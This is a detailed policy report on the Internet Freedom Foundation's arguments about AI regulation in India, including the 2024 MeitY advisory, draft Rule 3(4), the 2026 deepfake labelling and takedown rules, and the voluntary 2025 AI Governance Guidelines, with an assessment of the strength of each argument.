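# The Internet Freedom Foundation's demands for enforceable AI accountability in India

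## The Internet Freedom Foundation and its case against governing AI by advisory

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) is a digital rights organisation in New Delhi that works on free speech, surveillance, data protection, net neutrality and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). Its position on AI mainly concerns the legal form that regulation should take. IFF wants Parliament to pass laws that bind both companies and government departments and that courts can enforce. It opposes governing AI through ministry letters, voluntary codes, or rules that push online platforms to police their users. The ministry concerned is nearly always the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which draws its powers over online services from the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act).

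IFF grew out of SaveTheInternet.in, a net neutrality campaign, and launched on 15 August 2016 with eight founders, according to the encyclopedia entry *Internet Freedom Foundation*. *Parliamentarians' Guide to Digital Rights in India* (Panjiar and Jaiswal, 2023) describes it as a registered charitable trust. It supports court challenges, files requests under the Right to Information Act, 2005 (the basis of Project Panoptic, its tracker of facial recognition systems), comments on draft rules and writes briefs for members of Parliament before each session. It also campaigns in public. In early 2024 its posts argued against a tender for surveillance of polling stations, and then recorded the tender's withdrawal as "a small win".

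The lawyer Apar Gupta co-founded IFF and held the title of Founder Director by March 2026. He also writes newspaper columns under his own name. Gupta made the fullest criticism of India's 2024 AI advisory as a columnist, while IFF itself criticised the 2026 proposal to make advisories binding.

### What a company risks by ignoring each kind of instrument

The Constitution is India's highest law. It mainly binds the state, so a company is more likely to invoke it than to breach it. Article 19(1)(a) protects free speech, Article 19(2) lets the state restrict speech by "law" on listed grounds, and Article 226 lets a High Court set aside government action that exceeds its authority.

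Statutes come next. Parliament passes them and writes the penalties into them. Under section 69A of the IT Act, for example, the central government can order an online service to block content, and refusing is an offence punishable by up to seven years in prison.

Delegated legislation ranks below statutes. It consists of rules that the executive makes under a power in a statute, and it is valid only within the limits of that power. The IT Rules of 2021 are an example. Section 87(3) of the IT Act requires the government to lay such rules before Parliament. A platform that breaks the IT Rules risks losing its legal protection against liability for what its users post.

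An advisory ranks lower still. It is a letter or notice in which a ministry tells companies what to do, and the IT Act does not define it. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), described advisories as showing how the government is thinking but not creating binding rules under Indian law. Before the latest proposals, platforms could contest an advisory or fail to act on it without legal consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). A voluntary guideline, such as the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, is weaker still, because a company that disregards one loses only some goodwill with the government.

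On paper, then, an advisory should worry nobody. Companies do worry, and the reason lies in the protection that the IT Rules control.

### Safe harbour

Under the IT Act, an intermediary is a service that stores or transmits other people's content, such as a social network, search engine or web host. Section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for that content, a protection known as safe harbour. To qualify, they must observe due diligence and follow government-prescribed guidelines under section 79(2). They lose the protection under section 79(3)(b) if they have "actual knowledge" of unlawful content and fail to remove it.

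The second condition was once open to a dangerously broad reading. If any complaint could give a platform "actual knowledge", the platform would have to judge the lawfulness of every post someone complained about, and deleting the post would always be safer. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that actual knowledge must come through a court order or a government notification, so a private complaint alone no longer put safe harbour at risk.

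Safe harbour is a defence that a company pleads in court when somebody sues or prosecutes it, not a licence that a ministry can issue or cancel. Politicians nevertheless talk as though the government could withdraw it. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose safe harbour unless Mark Zuckerberg apologised for the brief removal of one of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Facebook reels, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). Section 79 does not make safe harbour conditional on an apology. But a company with hundreds of millions of Indian users is reluctant to test its defence in court after a quarrel with the government, so even a weak instrument has some force.

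It is also uncertain whether a company that develops a chatbot is an intermediary. According to PSA's *Analysis*, the definition covers someone who handles electronic records "on behalf of another person", but a chatbot composes its own answers. The government has not settled the question. It told Parliament on 29 July 2026 that the status of a generative AI service depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to the ANI news agency's report *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

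### The advisory of 1 March 2024

MeitY had already sent intermediaries advisories about deepfakes in November and December 2023, mainly reminding them of duties they already had. (The law firm JSA dates the second to 23 December; the ministry's press release is from 26 December.) IFF objected to this approach in its *Parliamentarian's Guide to Digital Rights* (2024). It told members of Parliament that informal remarks by ministers and unnamed officials had caused confusion, and that policy built on a few closed-door meetings with technology platforms might be counterproductive.

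In February 2024, a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Modi was a fascist, and it replied that experts had characterised some of his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister at MeitY, alleged a breach of Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules. The Wire found the allegation hard to follow, since the rule requires intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to stop their users from posting misleading material, and no user had posted anything. Google did not contest the legal claim, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable".

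The advisory followed on 1 March. *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (JSA, 2024) linked it to the Gemini row and the December advisory. MeitY addressed it to all intermediaries and platforms, and much of it restated existing duties about unlawful content. It newly required companies to obtain the government's "explicit permission" before offering any "unreliable" AI model, large language model or algorithm to users on what the ministry called the Indian Internet (quoted in Sinha, 2024, *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*). Companies also had to label such models and ensure that their systems permitted no bias or discrimination. They had fifteen days to report to MeitY on the action they had taken, which Lexplosion (2024), a compliance firm, counted as a deadline of 16 March.

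The text gave no test for unreliability. Every large language model makes mistakes, so the permission requirement, read literally, covered all of them, from Google's products to a student's experiment on a public website.

Chandrasekhar tried to narrow the advisory on X on 4 March. King Stubb & Kasiva's *MeitY Issues AI Advisory for Large Platforms* (2024) records two posts. In the first, he wrote that the advisory was aimed at significant platforms and did not apply to startups. In the second, he reminded companies that unlawful content could expose them to criminal liability and the loss of safe harbour, and suggested that those putting AI platforms on the public internet could reduce the risk by asking for permission first. But the advisory contained no exemption for startups, and section 79 does not give a company immunity for asking a ministry's permission.

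On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and the status report. The permission requirement was removed "presumably due to industry concerns", according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). Most of the other requirements remained. Companies still had to label under-tested models as possibly unreliable before offering them to Indian users, keep unlawful content and bias out of their systems, and mark synthetic media so that people could identify it. MeitY again tied these requirements to due diligence under the IT Rules.

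### Gupta's objection and the replies to it

Gupta made the legal case against the advisory in an opinion article for The Hindu. He argued that the IT Act does not define an "advisory" and that MeitY has no residual power to regulate beyond what the Act gives it. The ministry had withheld the texts from the public. Companies obeyed anyway, so the government got the effect of a regulation without making one that anybody could examine or challenge. IFF appears to have published no comparably detailed statement of its own on the March 2024 advisory.

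The factual parts of the foundation's case are well supported. On 12 March, eleven days after the advisory and three days before its withdrawal, lawyers at Khaitan & Co confirmed to DataGuidance's *India* (2024) that the text was still not on MeitY's website. TaxGuru, an Indian tax and law site, later gave much the same account as Gupta: platforms followed advisories to manage risk, and no provision made compliance a condition of safe harbour.

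Gupta's objection about residual powers is strong against the permission requirement but much weaker against the reminders that surrounded it. Article 73 of the Constitution extends the Union's executive power to all matters on which Parliament can legislate, and in *Ram Jawaya Kapur v. State of Punjab* (1955) the Supreme Court accepted that the executive may act without prior legislation as long as it does not infringe anyone's rights. MeitY may therefore write to Google to remind it of the IT Rules, but it may not use the same authority to require companies to get its consent before releasing a lawful product.

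Ministers replied that the advisory was not binding, which would mean there was nothing to challenge. That is hard to reconcile with a deadline for status reports and a minister's public warning about criminal liability. A lawyer who had read all three would probably not have advised a company to ignore the advisory.

Some lawyers looked for a legal basis in the IT Rules. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan (2024) read the replacement advisory as widening the due diligence that intermediaries must carry out. That reading fits the passages on users' unlawful content, which have a counterpart in Rule 3(1)(b), but not prior permission, which had no counterpart in the IT Rules. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* acknowledged that the legal basis was uncertain but welcomed the intention, since India had no dedicated AI law and regulation was "the need of the hour".

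Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher in Singapore, gave the episode its most favourable reading. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, published by ISAS in May 2024, he took the reversal as a sign of nimble policy because the government had heard the objections and changed course within two weeks. A statute would have taken longer to amend. Yet Nachiappan also found that the advisory did not identify its targets, refer to an existing law, explain the consequences of non-compliance or define its key terms. A public consultation would probably have caught all of these problems before 1 March. The correction came quickly because startups and investors had protested loudly, and an advisory that troubled people with less influence might have stayed in force.

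### Draft Rule 3(4)

For two years the government could answer critics by pointing out that its advisories were not binding. On 30 March 2026, MeitY proposed to change that in draft amendments to the IT Rules, separate from the deepfake rules it had notified in February. The draft includes a new Rule 3(4), which TaxGuru's *Draft amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* (2026) reproduces in full.

Clause (a) would oblige an intermediary to comply with any advisory, guideline, clarification, code of practice, order or standard operating procedure that MeitY issues on the meaning or implementation of the duties in Part II of the IT Rules. Clause (b) would require each instrument to be in writing, specify its legal basis, define whom it covers and what they must do, and be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules. Clause (c) would make compliance part of due diligence under section 79. MeitY called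 the package "clarificatory and procedural", but JSA (2026), advising companies, said it would turn what had been reputational pressure into an express legal obligation. JSA added that clients would need a formal process for receiving and carrying out ministry communications.

IFF responded the same day with a "First Read", which NewsClick's *MeitY Draft Rules an SOS for Digital Rights* (2026) printed in full. IFF demanded that MeitY withdraw the draft rules, and its legal argument has two main parts.

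One of IFF's arguments rests on *Shreya Singhal*. IFF argued that Rule 3(4) would lower the constitutional threshold by giving a ministry's letters the same standing as court orders and formal notifications. This is the weaker part of its case, because the Court was interpreting section 79(3)(b), which concerns knowledge of particular unlawful content. Rule 3(4) would operate through the separate due diligence condition in section 79(2). The spirit of the judgment supports IFF, but its holding does not directly cover the new rule.

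The other part concerns the limits of rule-making and is harder to answer. Section 87(1) of the IT Act lets the government make rules to "carry out the provisions" of the Act. Clause (z) of section 87(2) covers the procedure for blocking content under section 69A, and clause (zg) covers guidelines for intermediaries under section 79. IFF argued that neither clause lets MeitY create new duties by letter, and it relied on the *Kunal Kamra* case. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others challenged a 2023 amendment that let a government fact-check unit flag online content about the central government's business as false. Platforms that kept flagged content up would risk losing their safe harbour. Two judges of the Bombay High Court split, and in September 2024 a third, Justice A.S. Chandurkar, decided against the government. He held, among other grounds, that neither clause properly authorised the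 amendment. MeitY's 2026 draft cites the same two clauses as its authority.

The government can cite Section 79(2) in reply. It requires intermediaries to observe "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe", and an advisory sounds much like a guideline. But in the IT Act "prescribed" means prescribed by rules, and rules go before Parliament. Rule 3(4) would authorise MeitY to issue further instruments that never go before Parliament. SFLC.in, a technology law group in Delhi, raised this objection and added that advisories are not "law" within the meaning of Article 19(2), so the state cannot use them to restrict speech.

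MeitY's drafters evidently meant the requirement that each instrument name its legal basis as a safeguard, and it would force the ministry to supply something that Nachiappan found missing from the March 2024 advisory. IFF dismissed the requirement as circular, pointing out that nothing obliges MeitY to publish the instruments, so an official could privately cite section 79(3)(b) and consider the requirement met. IFF compared this to a student caught cheating who asks to carry on because he has declared that he is not cheating. Its later comments to the ministry, republished in The Wire's *Neither 'Clarificatory' Nor 'Procedural'* (2026), gave an example of the secrecy. On 2 January 2026, MeitY had written privately to X about its chatbot Grok, alleging failures of due diligence.

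IFF's dismissal goes somewhat too far. JSA noted that an instrument that overreaches could be challenged under Article 226, because it must be consistent with the Act and the Rules. Clause (a) also limits the subject matter to duties already in Part II, a limit that the First Read does not discuss. Had Rule 3(4) been in force on 1 March 2024, a company could have argued that no duty in Part II concerns permission to release an AI model, and it might well have won. But it would have faced a fifteen-day deadline, and its defence for every post on its service would have been in doubt until the court ruled. Few companies would take that risk over one letter. Users, whose speech would be at stake, could not sue if they never learned of the letter. The safeguard is real, but it depends on platforms being willing to sue, and IFF's prediction of "over-compliance and over-censorship" is a reasonable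 guess about how they would behave.

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* also rejected the description of the changes as procedural. IFF had asked for fifteen more days of consultation. According to SFLC.in's *The Draft IT Rules Amendment 2026* (2026), MeitY eventually moved the deadline from 14 April to 7 May.

MeitY has not dropped the draft. On 22 August 2026, an official indicated that the ministry might notify the compliance rule separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). No notification appears to have followed by early December.

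The government has continued to issue advisories. One in November 2026 asked streaming services and news sites to take more care in nine areas, including AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). A MeitY advisory, reported on 2 December in Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026), asked platforms to share government takedown notices with the users affected and tell them what rule they had allegedly broken. This is more openness than users had before, but they cannot enforce an advisory in court if a platform withholds the notice.

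## Its objections to the deepfake amendments

Apar Gupta had criticised MeitY for using the 2024 advisory to regulate without making a formal regulation. That complaint does not apply to the deepfake amendments to the IT Rules, which are delegated legislation and bind every intermediary. MeitY published a draft on 22 October 2025, notified the final rules on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force ten days later. IFF accepted that deepfakes cause real harm, but opposed both the draft and the final rules, objecting that MeitY was again making platforms police their users.

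### How the rules work

The amendments regulate what they call synthetically generated information (SGI). MeitY's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) defined SGI as any information created or altered by computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition covered text as well as pictures, with no exemptions. Services that offered tools for making SGI had to mark the output with a label or identifier covering at least 10% of a picture or the first 10% of a sound recording. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India had to ask uploaders whether their material was SGI, check the answers by technical means and label any SGI before publishing it. The draft set no removal deadlines.

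The final text, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), covers only audio, images and video that look or sound real and depict a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for the real thing. It excludes good-faith editing that does not distort the original, good-faith documents and teaching or research material, and changes that only improve accessibility or clarity. It drops the 10% rule, but labels must now be prominent and audio must start with a spoken notice. Where technically feasible, the tool must also embed permanent metadata that identifies the service that made the file, not the person who used it. Large platforms must still collect declarations, check them and label SGI before publication.

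MeitY also required services with SGI tools to use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or sharing unlawful SGI. Under the rules, this includes sexual and obscene material, false documents, material connected with explosives or arms, and false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. MeitY also shortened the removal deadlines for all posts, including those made without AI.

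In April 2026 MeitY proposed a further change that, ThePrint reported, would require the label to stay clearly visible throughout the content, so a notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. The definition, exemptions and deadlines would not change. The change is part of the same package as draft Rule 3(4) and still appears to be a proposal.

### Definition, labels and monitoring

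IFF called the October draft "well-intentioned but dangerously expansive", according to CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India’s draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy. IFF argued that the draft's definition could cover satire, remix videos and harmless photo edits. It was right, since even a brightened holiday photograph would meet the draft's test of appearing authentic. The final definition removed most of that problem. An opinion piece, The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026), objected that the definition still depends on how real something looks and not on harm or intent. Looking real is a reasonable test for requiring a label, because labels tell viewers what they cannot see for themselves, but it is a poor test for prohibiting content.

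By February IFF had shifted its objection to the prohibitions. Its statement, which NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* printed in full, warned that the ban on deceptive depictions could cover parody and political commentary. The rules contain no exception for either. IFF also said that the ban on false documents "could criminalize" legitimate uses of AI. That claim goes too far, because the rules place a duty on the service and create no new offence for the user. India's criminal code also treats a document as false only where somebody acted dishonestly or fraudulently, and a court would probably read the phrase the same way in the rules.

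IFF argued that mandatory labels were compelled speech, and that determined deceivers would ignore the rule while ordinary users bore the burden. The first argument was strongest against a label covering a tenth of the picture. IFF's February statement did not repeat that argument, but the April proposal revived the dispute. According to CADE's *Indian digital rights group criticises latest proposed changes to IT Rules*, IFF told the ministry that platforms may lose control of a video once people download, edit and repost it. IFF also complained of "consultation fatigue", because MeitY had changed its proposals while the public was still commenting on them. But MeitY has a sensible reason for wanting a continuous label, since a person who sees only the middle of a video will miss a notice at the beginning.

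IFF's objection to proactive monitoring is stronger. Platforms must use automated tools to stop SGI that violates "any law for the time being in force", and no software can apply the whole of Indian law. IFF considers this requirement incompatible with section 79 and *Shreya Singhal*. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions, says that platforms will not lose safe harbour for removing content under the rules, but this does not protect platforms that leave content up. A large platform that "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" SGI in breach of the rules is treated as having failed in its due diligence. It is unclear whether "knowingly" also applies to "failed to act", and a cautious company will assume that it does not. Platforms therefore have a reason to delete even lawful jokes, because the rules do not penalise them for doing so and they may lose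 safe harbour if they leave up an unlawful fake.

The rules may also exceed MeitY's powers. They cite the same two clauses of section 87(2) that Justice Chandurkar found insufficient in the *Kunal Kamra* case. It is also unsettled whether generative AI services are intermediaries. SFLC.in said in its comments on the draft that they are not, and that Parliament would need to amend the IT Act before MeitY could regulate them this way.

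### The deadlines

IFF's February statement gives the right numbers, but it attaches some of them to the wrong duties.

| Deadline | What IFF said | What the notified text provides |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Government takedown orders, down from 36 hours "in the draft" | Court orders and government orders, under Rule 3(1)(d). The 36 hours came from the existing rules, not the draft |
| 2 hours | Orders of the Grievance Appellate Committee, down from 24 hours | Individuals' complaints about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, under Rule 3(2)(b), down from 24 hours |
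| 7 days | User complaints to large platforms, down from 15 days | User complaints to any intermediary, under Rule 3(2)(a)(i), down from 15 days |
| 36 hours | Urgent complaints, down from 72 hours | Requests to remove the kinds of content listed in Rule 3(1)(b), down from 72 hours |

IFF's error about the two-hour deadline matters most. On its account, the Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed body that hears users' appeals against platforms, would already have decided the case. Under the actual rule, the platform has to act on an individual's complaint before anyone independent has looked at it, which makes wrongful removal more likely than IFF's description suggests. The same provision also helps victims of fake sexual imagery the most, as Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026) pointed out.

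IFF argued that such short deadlines "eliminate any meaningful human review" and push platforms towards automated removal. According to SabrangIndia, citing the newspaper Mint, the government replied that platforms can act within minutes and that its requests make up a small share of all removals. A platform can delete a post in minutes, but deciding whether an impersonation is fraud or comedy can take much longer, particularly for a small web host with nobody on duty at night.

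### Identity, notice and consultation

The rules warn users that if they make unlawful SGI, the platform may identify them and disclose their identity to the victim or someone acting for the victim. IFF said that this "bypasses judicial oversight" and exposes people to harassment, because the clause does not require a court order or an order in a criminal investigation. IFF did not mention that the clause begins "in accordance with applicable law", which would let a platform refuse a request that no law supports, though the clause does not specify which law applies or who decides. Rule 4(2), an older rule on tracing the first sender of a message, expressly requires a court order or an order under section 69 of the IT Act, but MeitY did not copy that wording into this clause.

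Rule 3(1)(cb) adds to the risk. It requires "appropriate action" on violations involving SGI that is lawful but needs a label, including the listed measures, such as account suspension and identity disclosure. Read literally, the rule could allow a missing label to trigger consequences designed for unlawful material. MeitY probably did not intend this, but its *Corrigenda* (2026), issued on 26 February, corrected only references to criminal statutes.

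IFF also objected that people whose posts the government orders removed often receive neither a copy of the notice nor a hearing. MeitY promised transparent and accountable removals in its October 2025 release, *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021*, and officials must now give reasons for their orders. But the reasons go to the platform, and the February amendments do not require anyone to pass them on to the user. In its December 2026 advisory, MeitY asks platforms to do so, but the request does not cover blocking orders under section 69A, according to Hindustan Times.

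IFF's last complaint was that MeitY had introduced sweeping provisions without consulting anyone. IFF is right, since the October draft contains no prohibited categories, shorter deadlines or disclosure of identity. The IT Act does not require MeitY to consult before making rules, so the complaint is more about fairness than legality. Even so, MeitY might well have caught the loose drafting of Rule 3(1)(cb) if it had consulted.

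### One satirical video under the rules

Suppose a comedian uses an online AI tool to make a lifelike 40-second video of a state minister promising to fill the city's potholes with his own election posters. The video is SGI because it is realistic and depicts a real person, so a cartoon of the same joke would not qualify.

The tool's operator must first have measures to block the video if it is likely to deceive. If it isn't, the tool must label it and embed the identifier. IFF already sees a failure here, because an automated filter has to screen satire under rules that don't exempt it.

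When the comedian uploads the video to a large platform, the platform asks whether it is synthetic, checks the answer and displays a label. The AI tool's own label would have covered a tenth of the frame under the October draft, and would stay on screen for all 40 seconds under the April proposal. The label helps the comedian somewhat, because a labelled video is harder to call deceptive.

The minister then complains of impersonation, and the platform has two hours to respond. Suppose it decides the video is plainly a joke and leaves it up. At 11 a.m. an authorised police officer, ranked Deputy Inspector General or higher, sends a written order stating why the video is unlawful. The platform must take the video down by 2 p.m. The comedian may learn of the order only when the video disappears, and the minister may meanwhile ask the platform for the comedian's name.

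To get the video back, the comedian can complain to the platform, which has seven days to answer, and then appeal to the Grievance Appellate Committee, which aims to decide within 30 days. The appeal may take more than a month, compared with three hours for removal. The committee reviews only the platform's decision, so the comedian would have to petition a High Court to challenge the police officer's order.

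### The government's case and the other critics

MeitY wrote in its background note to the draft that people use deepfakes to spread misinformation, damage reputations, influence elections and commit financial fraud, according to Tattle (2025). It later added sexual imagery made without consent and child abuse material in its FAQ. Fake sexual images spread quickly, and a platform that waits a day to remove one may be too late to help. MeitY can use safe harbour as leverage to make companies build the checks.

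The ministry also responded to some of its critics. Aryan (2025) reported in *AI content norms unimplementable* that internet companies, through their industry association, had called the draft "unimplementable". MeitY then dropped the 10% label requirement, left out plain text, added the exclusions and required metadata only where feasible. IFF still called the final rules "a regression" from the draft. That criticism is fair on deadlines and identity disclosure, but not on the definition or the labels.

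Other civil society groups accepted more of the plan. WITNESS (2025), an international organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, welcomed the aim and proposed revisions rule by rule. It wanted disclosure of how content is made, with duties for those involved at every stage of AI production, not only for intermediaries. It also endorsed IFF's concerns and quoted Gupta's recommendation that MeitY withdraw the draft. IT for Change (2025), an Indian non-profit, also supported the aim but argued that labels and declarations do not address how fast synthetic content spreads. It objected partly that the rules did too little, whereas IFF objected mainly to the power they gave the state.

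### Is IFF inconsistent?

IFF wants binding law on AI, yet it opposed the first binding rules India made for AI-generated content. In its February statement, it said that AI does need regulation but that the government had used the rules to expand its censorship powers. It wanted the risks handled outside the safe harbour framework.

The foundation's objections to the SGI rules are mostly consistent with its demand for enforceable AI law. The rules do not regulate how government departments use AI, they give people harmed by AI no right to compensation, and a ministry, not Parliament, issued them.

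IFF's argument is less convincing on sexual deepfakes. It called the aim of curbing them legitimate, but its February statement offered victims no alternative to the two-hour rule. It could have supported that deadline for intimate images and opposed it for impersonation, where satire is at risk. IFF had also reminded MeitY of the January 2025 draft report's view that existing law already covers malicious deepfakes. That is an awkward view for an advocate of new law to cite, though IFF seems to have meant to show that the ministry was contradicting itself.

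### The courts and the future of safe harbour

No court appears to have ruled on the SGI rules by early December 2026. Of the two closest decisions, the Bombay High Court's judgment in *Kunal Kamra* would help a challenger, while the Karnataka High Court's dismissal of X's case against government takedown notices would help the government.

The government may meanwhile amend the IT Act, under which the rules are made. It is considering withdrawing section 79's general protection from platforms that use algorithms to rank or promote posts, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). Only messaging services that do not interfere with content would keep it. An official argued that a platform that decides what people see is no longer just a pipeline. The talks are at an early stage.

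Officials also want users to be able to ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and intimate images of themselves. One told Business Standard that removing most such content currently requires a police complaint or a court order. Yet Rule 3(2)(b) already lets victims complain to the platform and gives it two hours to act, so the official either didn't know about the rule or thinks it isn't working.

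An amendment would at least go through Parliament, as IFF asks. But a platform liable for every post it ranks would have even more reason to delete doubtful ones. The change could also weaken the SGI rules, because their main sanction is the loss of safe harbour, which such a platform would no longer have. Parliament would need to write a new penalty for missing the deadlines.

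## The binding duties and remedies it wants in place of voluntary guidelines

IFF asked for a law that would impose duties on companies and government departments before they use risky systems, and give people somewhere to complain afterwards. It made its demands in two responses to MeitY's general AI policy. The first, early in 2025, answered a draft report on AI governance, and the second, in November, criticised the final, voluntary India AI Governance Guidelines (the 2025 Guidelines). Some of the demands are clear enough to draft into law, while others have little detail beyond a heading.

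### What the 2025 Guidelines do

MeitY opened the draft report for comment on 6 January 2025. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, a subcommittee the ministry set up in November 2023 wrote the report. IFF complained that the 20-day comment period was too short and that MeitY published the documents only in English and accepted replies only through an online form. The ministry later extended the deadline to 27 February, as Adgully's *MeitY extends deadline for AI governance guidelines feedback* reported, and received more than 2,500 submissions.

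A new drafting committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, then wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which MeitY released on 5 November. The committee included MeitY officials and Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal. It adapted seven principles from a Reserve Bank of India committee's work on finance: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable design, and safety, resilience and sustainability.

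IFF objected most to the principle on innovation, whose key sentence reads, "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." IFF's analysis, republished as The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, treats this as a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators are uncertain. Read literally, the sentence applies only when other things are equal, so a regulator who expects a welfare system to cut off eligible people may still reject that system. IFF's objection is stronger in practice, because an official with no data on harm can easily decide that other things are equal.

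IFF also wrote that the framework expects regulators to deal with harms once they are real, not to anticipate them, which overstates the committee's position. The committee told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary, but it also told them to prioritise "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being", so its instructions also cover harms that have not happened yet.

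The committee saw no need for a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It relied on existing statutes, amended where they leave gaps, and on sector regulators. Companies would adopt voluntary codes, certify themselves and publish transparency reports. The government might reward them with public endorsements or access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products with some legal immunity. Some voluntary measures might become compulsory as the industry matures.

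IFF described a trial period of 9 to 12 months, after which MeitY would consider mandatory requirements if self-regulation had failed. The committee promised less, writing only that binding enforcement "may be necessary" after voluntary compliance, and that MeitY "may publish a schedule" for compliance within 9 to 12 months. It didn't set a test for failure or a date for a decision.

The document is also inconsistent about what should be compulsory. In its recommendations, the committee wanted the government to "mandate" grievance mechanisms and "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors, but in its practical advice to industry, it listed the grievance mechanism among the things that "should" guide companies.

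### Why IFF thinks guidelines are not enough

The simplest argument the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF, 2025) makes in its March summary of the submission is that ethical principles such as transparency and accountability often remain aspirational without enforcement. This is hard to dispute, and the government largely accepts it. In its February 2026 explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the government's Press Information Bureau (2026) acknowledged that voluntary frameworks lack legal enforceability and that users often lack accessible and effective ways to complain. The lawyer Pawan Duggal made the same criticism to the German broadcaster DW and called for a dedicated AI law. But his law would also give AI systems conditional personality rights, which goes far beyond anything in IFF's two texts.

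IFF also wants the law to treat AI harms as possible violations of the Constitution. Besides free speech under Article 19, it relies on Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law, and Article 21, which protects life and personal liberty. If a welfare department's software treats Dalit applicants worse, they have no grounds to go to court under the 2025 Guidelines' "fairness and equity" principle, but they can petition a High Court under Article 14, and the department must then justify what it did. Applicants already have this right, but IFF's proposal would make departments consider it before buying the software and would help courts see an algorithm's errors as a legal wrong.

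IFF's last main argument is that bodies inside a ministry cannot check the state. The committee proposed an inter-ministerial AI Governance Group, an expert committee to advise it and a larger role for the existing AI Safety Institute. IFF welcomed the added expertise and coordination, but objected that all three bodies would be under MeitY's influence and would lack an independent statutory mandate, guaranteed resources and clear power to stop a harmful deployment. It also wanted reserved places for civil society and affected communities.

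IFF's point about MeitY's orbit was only partly right in November 2025, since the committee had suggested the government's Principal Scientific Adviser as chair of the governance group, but events have since moved closer to IFF's description. In April 2026 the government created the group as the AI Governance and Economic Group, chaired by Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*. MeitY then appointed the expert committee from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, as News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reported. A minister whose job includes promoting AI now chairs the body that oversees its governance. The group can coordinate policy, but it is unlikely to order another ministry to switch off a system.

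IFF also welcomed the final text's changes to the draft's language on marking AI-generated content, which it had read as a call to fingerprint content with identity markers. It welcomed the text's acknowledgement that AI is probabilistic and can cause harm. Overall, IFF judged that India had a more complete industrial strategy than rights framework.

### What IFF would put into law

IFF states most of its demands in a line or two, so the table's middle column describes how such duties usually work, and the last column shows how much detail IFF has given.

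| Demand | How it would work | How far IFF has worked it out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Strict duties for uses such as policing and welfare, few for simple chatbots | Fairly clear: IFF names the EU AI Act as a model and gives examples, but no full list |
| Independent audits | An outside auditor tests a system against legal standards | IFF wants legislation to require them, but has not said who approves or pays the auditors |
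| Algorithmic impact assessments | The operator studies likely harms before deployment | IFF wants a legal duty to publish them, with the contents left open |
| Public registers | Departments list the algorithms they use, with their purpose and supplier | Clear aim, especially for welfare and policing, but no format |
| Tests for caste and other proxy discrimination | An auditor compares results between groups | Clear problem, no threshold for failure |
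| Human alternative | A person who fails an automated check can get the service another way | Fairly clear: an explicit right covering essential services |
| Ombuds or tribunal | A dedicated body hears complaints about algorithms | A heading, without powers or membership |
| Rights against companies | People enforce protection from algorithmic discrimination directly against a business | A goal for future campaigning |

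The largest gap in IFF's demands is that it has defined the individual duties more clearly than the law that would contain them. It acknowledged this in November 2025, writing that it would keep pressing for a statute and for legal recognition of AI harms while it develops "our own understanding of what specific shape it should take".

A lender that leaves caste out of its data can still discriminate by proxy, because surnames and postcodes often reveal caste. Suppose its software approves 60% of upper-caste applicants and 40% of Dalit applicants with the same incomes and repayment records. An auditor would find the gap by comparing the groups, then check whether it shrinks when an input such as postcode is removed. But the auditor needs to know each applicant's caste, so somebody has to collect or guess it. IFF also wants strong data protection, and its summary does not explain how to reconcile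 that with the need for caste data. A law could allow auditors to hold the data separately and use it only for testing, though some applicants would still be nervous, with good reason.

For rights against companies, IFF relied on Supreme Court decisions holding private bodies to constitutional standards. In *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023), a majority held that people can enforce Articles 19 and 21 against private parties. But Article 14, the equality guarantee, is addressed to "the State", so a rejected loan applicant would struggle to use it against a private bank, and IFF needs Parliament to act on such equality claims.

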